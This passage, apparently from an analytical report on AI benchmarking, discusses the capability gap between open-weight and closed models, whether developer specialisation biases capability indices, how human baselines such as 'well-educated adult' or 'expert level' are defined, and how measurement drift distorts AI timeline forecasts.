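Each additional 200 points in the last row triples the odds of solving a given task. Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beats it on mathematics alone.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, but 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar overall score, had almost the same results as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tests. This suggests that the gap is wider on PortBench because PortBench separates these models more, not because DeepSeek had prepared for public benchmarks. The clearest difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is in mathematics, where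 DeepSeek V4 Pro led by 3 to 7 points.

This comparison involves only two models, and OpenAI may also have prepared GPT-5.4 mini for public tests. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks, so the exact tie in cybersecurity means little. Still, these results don't require a special explanation for the Chinese model. The gap may be smaller on DeepSeek's benchmarks partly because they separate strong models poorly.

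A faulty installation could also have lowered the model's scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it had rented and reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result to rule this out.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer and smaller estimate of the gap, about three months. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

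This doesn't establish that the gap fell from seven or eight months to three, because the tests and the timing differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grows by a day each day until a new release reduces it. Epoch AI's seven months is an average over the whole release cycle, while Raschka's figure comes from one day, a month after a release. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch and Kimi K3 was 95, which suggests that Chinese developers have been catching up, though these are only a few selected releases.

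### How far open models trail closed ones

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), while the best American models are closed. Measuring the gap between the countries is therefore largely the same as measuring the gap between open and closed models. The first serious test of the difference came recently with Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list. On 3 December it was 177 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

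Other estimates of the lag use different tests. Epoch AI measured it on the ECI in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate and one from a benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture from photos. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives figures for cybersecurity. So does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests.

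| Date | Source | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| July 2026 | AISI | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Longer simulated attacks | 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
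| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | 3 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general, but the last two rows exaggerate the difference. Barry's estimate is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later. The figures from May and July are closer in time and differ less. AISI's two figures are both for GLM-5.2, which matched a newer Claude model on short tasks than it did on long ones. So the lag varies almost as much within cybersecurity as it does between cybersecurity and general capability.

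Another approach is to ask when an open model first managed a particular task. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working cyberattacks from start to finish. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. Passing the same broad threshold doesn't make the two models equally skilled, but this estimate of the gap doesn't depend on how benchmarks are weighted.

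Trends also vary with the choice of test. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate Artificial Analysis metrics and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the forecast date itself. It comes from a different index, so it isn't an exact test of the forecast, but it is closer to the flat average than to zero.

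The gap between open and closed models can change differently in points than in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of eight. Epoch AI's figures of eight points and four months imply that the leading closed models were gaining about 24 points a year. If that pace fell to 12 points a year, the same eight-point gap would equal eight months instead of four.

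### Whether specialisation is bias

The results in cybersecurity and coding raise the question of whether a developer's special strength should count as bias. The effect can be large. GPT-6 Astra's position relative to Claude Fable 5.1 changes by five points, or about four months of progress, when the two are compared on only the ECI's software benchmarks instead of the whole index.

As with any differential item functioning (DIF), the answer depends on the purpose of the score. A government worried about hacking should care about the lag in cybersecurity, even if the lag in general capability is shorter. The question is harder to answer for a single general capability score, because people disagree about what it measures.

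Burnham describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on all kinds of task, and developers can only raise that ability. If a model does better on one kind of benchmark than its other scores predict, the excess probably comes from practice with the format or a peculiarity of the test, and an index should discount it. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. The excess then reflects ability as much as any other score in the index does. General capability in this world is only a weighted average, so whoever chooses the benchmarks partly decides which developer leads.

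Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, since such data would be less necessary if improvement in one area spread easily to others.

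By contrast, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, although the ECI includes those benchmarks and the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. The median correlation between benchmarks was lower within categories (0.68) than across them (0.79). If each category measured a separate ability, correlations should be higher within categories. But correlations would be high either way if all developers improve everything at once, and Epoch AI warns that the figures rest on few observations and depend on which models have scores on each benchmark.

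A better test is whether a strength carries over to new tasks of the same kind. A real advantage in software engineering, for example, should appear on both the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench. CAISI's results allow a rough version of this test for Claude Opus 4.6, whose overall score lies about halfway between those of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. Interpolating between those two models on the logistic curve gives expected scores of 77 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 61 per cent on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 and 60 per cent, and both differences are small enough to be chance.

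Burnham suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, to see whether its scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which would bias the choice.

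## Checking which humans define human level

Most people who read about an index want to know how models compare with people. Phrases such as "human level" and "better than experts" depend on a reference population, just as an IQ of 100 does. That population may be thousands of schoolchildren or three volunteers.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". The paper scores AI systems against this standard using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory from a century of factor analyses of people's test results. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and many narrower ones. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent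 of the score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
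| Total | 27% | 57% |

To earn points for memory storage, a system has to recall things such as a story, a face or a user's preferences without looking anything up, in a new session after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience.

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Claude Fable 5.2 is now 24 ECI points ahead of GPT-5, so we can infer little about current systems from a score of 57 per cent. The definition is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may disagree.

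### The norms in its items

Some items assume an adult who speaks English and follows American news. The culture examples include naming the US president, saying whether the US economy has been in recession, and completing a line from *White Christmas*. Three points are for English spelling, punctuation and usage. Most of the points for science, social science and history depend on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take after advanced school courses. Hendrycks and colleagues call the culture examples US-centric and list the reliance on English as a limitation.

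These items have little effect on the totals. A system gets full marks for history if it does well in any two of European, US, world and art history, so it needs no American history. The items that most clearly require American or English knowledge are those for culture (2 points) and English usage (3 points). GPT-5 earned 4 of these 5 points and GPT-4 earned 1. Without them, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 56 per cent (53 of 95 points), and GPT-4's would stay at 27 per cent (26 of 95). Running the whole set of tests in another language might change the totals more, as the gaps between languages on other benchmarks suggest.

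A bigger problem is that the human standard changes from one ability to the next.

| Ability (points) | What earns full marks | Which people set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Science (2) | The top mark in AP exams in two of three sciences | Roughly the best fifth of the pupils who take them |
| Writing (3) | 4 out of 6 on essays from the GRE | Applicants to graduate schools |
| Algebra (2) | Over 90% on the algebra part of a competition mathematics dataset | Entrants to American school contests |
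| Induction (4) | The 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | An unspecified human population |
| Theory of mind (2) | 87.5% and 85.4% on two benchmarks | The people whom the benchmarks' makers tested |
| Speed (10) | At least the average speed on ten tasks | Well-educated adults |

Hendrycks and colleagues report no human scores on the whole set of tests. They explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which takes more than a degree. The "well-educated adult" is therefore a fixed standard that most graduates would probably not meet. For illustration, if an adult had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of ten unrelated requirements, the chance of meeting all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which raises this chance, but there are far more than ten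 requirements, including multivariate calculus and generating short videos.

The percentile for Raven's matrices also depends on when the publisher tested its sample. Suppose the norms are 20 years old and scores on reasoning tests have kept rising by 2.2 IQ points a decade, the rate Pietschnig and Voracek found for 1987 to 2011. A result at the 90th percentile of the old norms, equivalent to an IQ of 119, would be about 115 on current norms, the 84th percentile. An AI system with that result in both formats would drop from 4 points to 2.

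### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the framework mainly by arguing that people keep changing the criteria for AGI, which makes it hard to say how far away it is. They start with tests of human abilities because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. They weight every ability equally because nobody knows which ones matter most in a machine. In people, scores on a reasoning test predict performance on many other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, and they don't treat a high score on Raven's matrices as a sign of overall intelligence.

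GPT-5's total depends on how the abilities are weighted. Averaging only nine of the ten gives a score between 52 per cent (without mathematics, or without reading and writing) and 63 per cent (without memory storage).

The harder question is whether to average at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets excellence in one ability compensate for the complete absence of another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

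M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak abilities more influence, and as p approaches 0 the result becomes the geometric mean. For example, two abilities at 60 per cent have the same ordinary average as one at 100 and one at 20, but their geometric means are 60 and 45.

Fourati starts from a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point above the published figure, and calculates a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

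Fourati is right that a system without long-term memory is not nearly as capable as the average suggests, but the replacement figures are fragile. A list that contains a zero has a geometric mean of zero, so Fourati substitutes one millionth for GPT-5's score on memory storage. Substituting 1 per cent would raise the geometric mean from 16 to 39 per cent, although the model would still remember almost nothing. Fourati supports the 24 per cent figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 (about 18 per cent). But the two scales measure different things, and GPT-6.2's score of 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show that it has acquired a long-term memory.

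Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection. They point out that a system could score 90 per cent overall despite a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. A model that can't store memories can reread a long record of its past work each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on projects that last for weeks. The ten scores are more informative than either kind of average, because someone choosing a model for a particular job can see which weaknesses matter.

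### Putting real people on the ECI's scale

Another approach is to start with people who have taken the benchmarks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds published human scores to the data behind the ECI's original method and treats each group of people as another model. These are the results in raw capability units, with some of the people in each group.

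| Group | Capability | Some of the people tested |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Online crowd workers |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | One computer science PhD student, on hard competition mathematics |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | People with or studying for a PhD in the subject, on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams totalling 40 mathematics students and experts, on FrontierMath |
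| Top performer | 4.53 | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

On this scale GPT-5 had a capability of 2.81, above the experts but below the committee. However, most groups have only two to four scores each, and the test conditions varied. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours and internet access, and their score counts every problem that at least one team solved. One of the expert scores, 89.8 per cent on MMLU, is an estimate from the benchmark's paper, not a measurement.

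Groups labelled "experts" can score quite differently on the same test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one group of experts scored 81.2 per cent, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7 per cent. A model that scored 75 per cent would be above expert level only if the second group set the standard. A group of skilled generalists, who had or were studying for PhDs in other fields, scored 21.9 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

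With all 38 benchmarks, the average human came out as more capable than the domain expert. The lab got a sensible order of groups only after removing eight benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. Several of these test common sense or visual reasoning that is easy for people and has been hard for models.

This absurd result arose because crowd workers had mostly taken benchmarks on which models did badly, so their fitted scores were high, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. Missing data explains much of the problem, since most of the expert groups moved back above the average human when the lab assumed that experts would score 100 per cent wherever ordinary people scored above 90.

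The other cause would remain even with complete data, because a single scale can't fit benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for models. Ordinary people beat many models on VPCT, the picture-based prediction test, but lose to them on GPQA Diamond. Dropping the eight benchmarks makes the scale more consistent but removes many of the tasks on which people had an advantage. The lab acknowledges that "expert level" on the remaining scale means expert level on technical questions with definite answers.

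### Four scales instead of one

In a later version, from late August 2026, the lab restored the missing benchmarks and gave every test-taker four abilities. Leaving aside the correction for guessing, the expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

where each θ is an ability and each a is how much the benchmark depends on it. A person can now be ahead of a model on a puzzle benchmark, which depends mainly on θ₁, and behind it on a science benchmark, which depends mainly on θ₂.

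The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The best models passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had just reached the level of the skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. They were probably ahead of average humans but still behind experts on fluid intelligence, which the lab estimated mainly from ARC-AGI and VPCT. The fourth ability covers old question-answering tests that nobody has run on current models.

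The result for science depends heavily on what the benchmark rewards. On a chemistry benchmark about hazardous knowledge, people with a chemistry PhD scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. The questions cover the whole field, but a working chemist knows only a small part of it very well. Every model since 2023 has outscored the experts on this measure, which suggests that the scale measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

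Experts' lead on puzzles is also uncertain. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability. Even with that assumption, the best models were ahead of average humans on fluid intelligence in six of the ten runs of the fit and behind in the other four. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen above 90 per cent, which may have closed the gap with experts.

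### Using the whole world as the reference group

Crowd workers and PhD students are easy to recruit, but they don't represent humanity well. Romero and colleagues tried to build scales on which "human level" would refer to everyone alive. They started from ADeLe, a system that rates each question's demands on 18 scales, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A language model assigns levels from 0 to 5 and above using published descriptions, without seeing how any AI model did on the question.

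ADeLe's designers assumed that about ten times fewer people can handle each level than the one below. Romero and colleagues tested this assumption using the formula

level = −log(p) / log(B)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is how many times smaller that share gets with each level. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 3.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so p has to be extrapolated. The human data came from two international school surveys (PISA and TIMSS), two reasoning tests (ICAR and the one in UK Biobank, a large British health study) and a set of questions written to check AI reliability. For each question, Romero and colleagues told a language model who had taken it and how many had got it right, then asked what share of the world's population would get it right.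 They told the model to allow for age, access to schooling, forgetting after school, health and language.

Estimates of B varied widely. B was about 32 for volume (how much work a task involves), 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. By the formula, one person in 133 could answer a level-3 question on knowledge, but only one in about 33,000 could handle level 3 on volume. If an AI system reached level 3 on both scales, far fewer people could match it on volume than on knowledge. For comprehension, B was about 1, so the levels barely separated hard questions from easy ones.

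The accuracy of these figures depends on the extrapolation. To check it, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as women or people from one country, and asked the models to estimate the results of everyone in the dataset.

| Test | Correlation with the true results, language models | Correlation, subgroup's own results unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
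| TIMSS | About 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models' estimates had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted results. On TIMSS, their errors were 12 to 16 points, and their estimates followed the true results less closely than the unadjusted figures did. TIMSS compares children from many countries, so it is the better guide to how the models would perform when the target is the whole world. Romero and colleagues report that the errors grew with cultural distance. They think better models and calibration could solve the problem.

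Even a perfect result on this check would not validate the estimates for the world's adults. The subgroup was always part of the group whose results the model had to estimate, but most of the world's adults are not in any of these datasets. For example, there are no results to check a guess about how a 60-year-old farmer who left school at 12 would do on a question for 14-year-olds. When the policy lab later placed people on ADeLe's scales, it considered the world estimates too fragile and used a much narrower reference group, taking only the actual results of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions.

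### Working time as a human baseline

METR's time horizons also rely on a human baseline, even though they use hours instead of scores, because the length of a task depends on who does it. Romero and colleagues see time as a more meaningful common unit than a benchmark score, but note that the people whose times are used, such as software engineers, are a very specific sample.

Suppose a programmer who knows a piece of software needs 20 minutes to fix a fault, and an equally skilled newcomer needs two hours. An AI system that fixes it has done either a 20-minute task or a two-hour task, depending on which programmer is used for comparison. If the same were true of every task, the choice of programmer would change the time horizon by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. At the rate Romero and colleagues cite, one doubling every seven months, that is about 18 months of progress. The newcomer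 is probably the fairer comparison with a model that has never seen the software, while the programmer who knows it is more relevant to a company deciding who should do the work.

A constant factor like this multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it changes the level of the trend but not its slope. The slope would change if familiarity saved proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones.

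How long a task takes people also depends on their tools. Many programmers now work with AI assistants, and a task that took them a day in 2022 may take an hour in 2026. If testers allow such tools, tasks get shorter each year and AI systems appear to improve more slowly. If testers forbid them, the unit of human time stays fixed but reflects a way of working that is disappearing.

How to count failed attempts is another hidden choice. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two others each give up after 8. The average is 3 hours if the tester counts only successes, and at least 5 if the tester counts everyone.

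### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition avoids theories of intelligence but still relies on norms. "Most" could be measured by number of occupations or by wages. If AI outperformed people in six out of ten occupations that together earned 45 per cent of all wages (illustrative figures), it would meet the definition by occupations but not by wages. Economic value also excludes unpaid work, such as caring for relatives, and changes with prices. Work that machines do cheaply may lose much of its market value, so the tasks the definition covers change as AI improves.

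In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, graders compare a model's finished work with a human professional's. The reference population is professionals in the occupations that OpenAI chose. A model that wins half of the comparisons is about as good as the people who supplied the work. If those people were better than most of their colleagues, the model would be too.

The tasks also come with instructions, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what a client wants and adjusting the work over several weeks. That may be one reason every model failed Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work.

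Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI from AI that can replace workers. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a system could match an educated adult on every mental test and still cost too much to employ.

Different definitions can thus lead to different conclusions about the same system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on the profile of abilities or on efficient learning, and it could not be settled under the economic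 definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the details are open to dispute. Aguilera Briones also points out that a company that sets the standard and profits from a particular verdict is a less independent judge, though not necessarily wrong.

### Whether tests work the same way for people and models

All these comparisons assume that a score means the same for a person and a model. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue against taking this for granted. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and its questions may be related to one another differently in models. The test could therefore give a model a score without measuring what it measures in people, just as a heart-rate monitor may display a number when attached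 to a robot arm with no pulse.

Sühr and colleagues use personality as their main example. Questionnaires often ask for agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some statements, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count as extraverted. A model that answers 5 to everything gets 5 on the normal statements and 1 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, close to the human average, even though its answers contradict one another. Researchers have observed this pattern in language models. Similar average scores are therefore poor evidence that models and people share a trait, and Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for measurement invariance first.

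The argument is weaker for tests of skill, because a model that solves an equation has solved it, whatever happened inside the model. Problems arise when people generalise from the test, as they reasonably do with a human. Someone who has passed a bar exam probably knows not to invent court cases, but that inference fails for language models that pass it. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

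In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested whether exam questions work the same way for students and chatbots. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school pupils and the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. They gave both tests 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

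In chemistry, the pupils and the chatbots had similar averages, 71 and 76 per cent respectively, but they got their marks on different questions.

| Chemistry question | Pupils right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Zeinfeld and colleagues then matched people and chatbots by their scores on the rest of the test. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. A stricter method, based on logistic regression and a minimum effect size, flagged ten questions in each test. In chemistry, four of the ten favoured the chatbots and six favoured the pupils.

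The number of flagged questions is uncertain because runs of one chatbot, like variants of one base model, are not independent. If the correlation between runs were 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the 120 chatbot responses would carry only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of people, but random people don't repeat one another's mistakes as runs of the same chatbot do. Still, differences of 40 or 50 percentage points in opposite directions are hard to explain by chance, and including two chatbot generations should have made the group more varied.

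People and models find some of the same things hard. Romero and colleagues cite research in which both did worse on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, as the difficulty increased. A common scale may therefore work for a narrow skill with a clear measure of difficulty, but it is much less safe to use one for a total score across many kinds of question.

### What a human baseline must specify

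A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, cited by both Romero and colleagues and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that human baselines in AI research were often too small and too poorly documented to support comparisons with models. Aguilera Briones's phrase "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what access and effort. A usable baseline needs at least the details below.

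| Detail | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many, from where, and how the testers recruited them | Three volunteers stand for humanity |
| Expertise | Training in the exact subject, and familiarity with the material | A newcomer's two hours replace an insider's 20 minutes |
| Level | Average, percentile, best individual or team | A gold medallist and a crowd worker both count as "human" |
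| Date | When the people took the test, and the year of any norms | A percentile refers to an earlier generation |
| Questions | Whether people and models answered the same ones, in which language | Experts have only hard tests and others only easy ones |
| Conditions | Time limit, pay, internet, AI tools and number of attempts | A model with search competes against people without it |
| Scoring | Who graded the answers, and how failed attempts count | The average time covers only those who finished |
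| Uncertainty | A margin of error for the people as well as the model | Two expert groups differ by 11.5 points |
| Comparability | Evidence that the questions work alike for both | Equal totals hide opposite strengths |
| Source | Who chose the standard, and what they gain from the result | A company certifies its own product |

Filling in the table often makes a claim less impressive. Under the policy lab's first classification, a model that scores 50 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset is "above the level of a skilled generalist". The full claim is that the model did better than one computer science PhD student, who scored 40 per cent.

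## Carrying measurement error into a timeline forecast

The simplest timeline forecast divides the distance to a target by the yearly pace of progress. In a hypothetical example, if the best model is 30 points short and the index rises by 15 points a year, the forecast is 2 years. Drift distorts both the distance and the pace.

Suppose that 3 of the 15 yearly points have come from drift for the past three years. The best model is then 9 points less capable than its score suggests, which puts it 39 points short of the target, and real progress is only 12 points a year:

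true wait = (30 + 9) / (15 − 3) = 3.25 years

Correcting only the pace gives 30 / 12 = 2.5 years, and correcting only the level gives 39 / 15 = 2.6 years.

The error can also run the other way. An index that tests models in English misses real gains if models are improving faster in other languages. If it has missed 3 points a year for three years, the calculation becomes

true wait = (30 − 9) / (15 + 3) = 1.17 years

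Drift adds 15 months to the wait, while an equally large error in the other direction subtracts only 10. A forecaster who doesn't know which error is present should therefore give a range that extends further on the late side than the early side.

These corrections apply only to forecasts of real ability. Someone who has bet that the ECI will reach 190 should leave the drift in the forecast, because it raises the score that settles the bet.

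Converting points into time horizons magnifies the error. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 9 points of accumulated drift would inflate the horizon by a factor of 2^(9/5), or about 3.5, so a forecaster would estimate a seven-hour horizon for a model whose actual horizon is two hours.

### When the trend survives the bias

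A bias that is the same for every model at every date does not change the slope. If the test format lowers every score by 5 points, the index still rises by 15 points a year. The level is wrong by 5 points, which moves the forecast date by 5 / 15 of a year, or four months. That error disappears if the target has the same bias, as when the target is the score of a particular model that took the same tests.

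A mistake in the unit is also harmless if it affects the whole scale equally. If every interval is 10 per cent too long, the gap and the pace both grow by 10 per cent, so the wait stays the same.

A one-off change is harder to handle. Imagine that all developers began practising for multiple-choice tests within the same few months, which raised every later score by 5 points. The slopes before and after the change would both be right, but a single line through all the data would be too steep. With evenly spread data and the change in the middle, the least-squares slope increases by

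1.5 × size of the step / length of the period

or 1.5 × 5 / 4 = 1.9 points a year over four years. Fitting the line only to the later models removes this error, but leaves fewer models to fit.

An analyst can't assume that a bias is constant just because its cause hasn't changed. Epoch AI's index has relied on English throughout, but the gap in scores between English and other languages has narrowed on some benchmarks, so the resulting bias has changed. To show that a bias is constant, an analyst has to estimate its size in at least two periods.

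### What the ECI trend predicted

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that capability was rising by 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend by three years to forecast a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, which is three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the lower anchor, 4.4 units equals an ECI of about 192. They also converted the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

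Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever is driving the trend. They tested how much the slope depends on the data by refitting the index to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median slope was 0.54, and 95 per cent of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42, just below that range. Refitting to random selections can show whether a few benchmarks dominate the trend, but it can't detect drift that affects most benchmarks at once.

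Another of their checks, which comes closer to testing for drift, compared benchmarks on which leading developers publish their own scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first kind, about 3 ECI points or two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of drift, but it suggests a realistic size of shift to use in a sensitivity test.

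The table compares the forecast with later scores, mostly from Epoch AI's published table. The forecast line starts at 2.75 units in October 2025, the level that the 2028 figure implies, and rises by 13.1 ECI points a year.

| Date | Leading model | Forecast | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | 153 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157 | 159 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162 |
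| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 167 | 174 |

The forecast was good for eight months and then was 7 points too low, or about six months of progress at the predicted pace. Even the top of the interval, 0.67 units a year, would have given only 170 in November.

Progress may have sped up, but the index has also changed since the forecast. Epoch AI has added benchmarks and replaced the fitting method, and old scores move when it refits. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 153.99 in an earlier version to 153.06 in the later table. Revisions of that size couldn't account for 7 points, although the newest model's score is the most exposed to revision. That score depends heavily on the newest benchmarks, and if the fit overestimates their difficulty, as Ho and colleagues suspect, the score of a model that does well on them will be too high.

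### Whether progress has sped up

A forecaster has to decide how much of the past trend to extrapolate from. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change of slope, the best fit placed the change in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. It increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had required before calling it an acceleration.

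They had tested the method on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations with no acceleration. Depending on the noise and the length of the record, the rate ranged from 14 to 54 per cent. Suppose that a forecaster gives an acceleration a 20 per cent chance beforehand (an illustrative figure) and that the method never misses one. After an alarm, the chance is

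0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.40

so the alarm alone should still leave the forecaster thinking that an acceleration probably hasn't happened.

Evidence beyond that one alarm also supports the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later releases. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

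The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training them under. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

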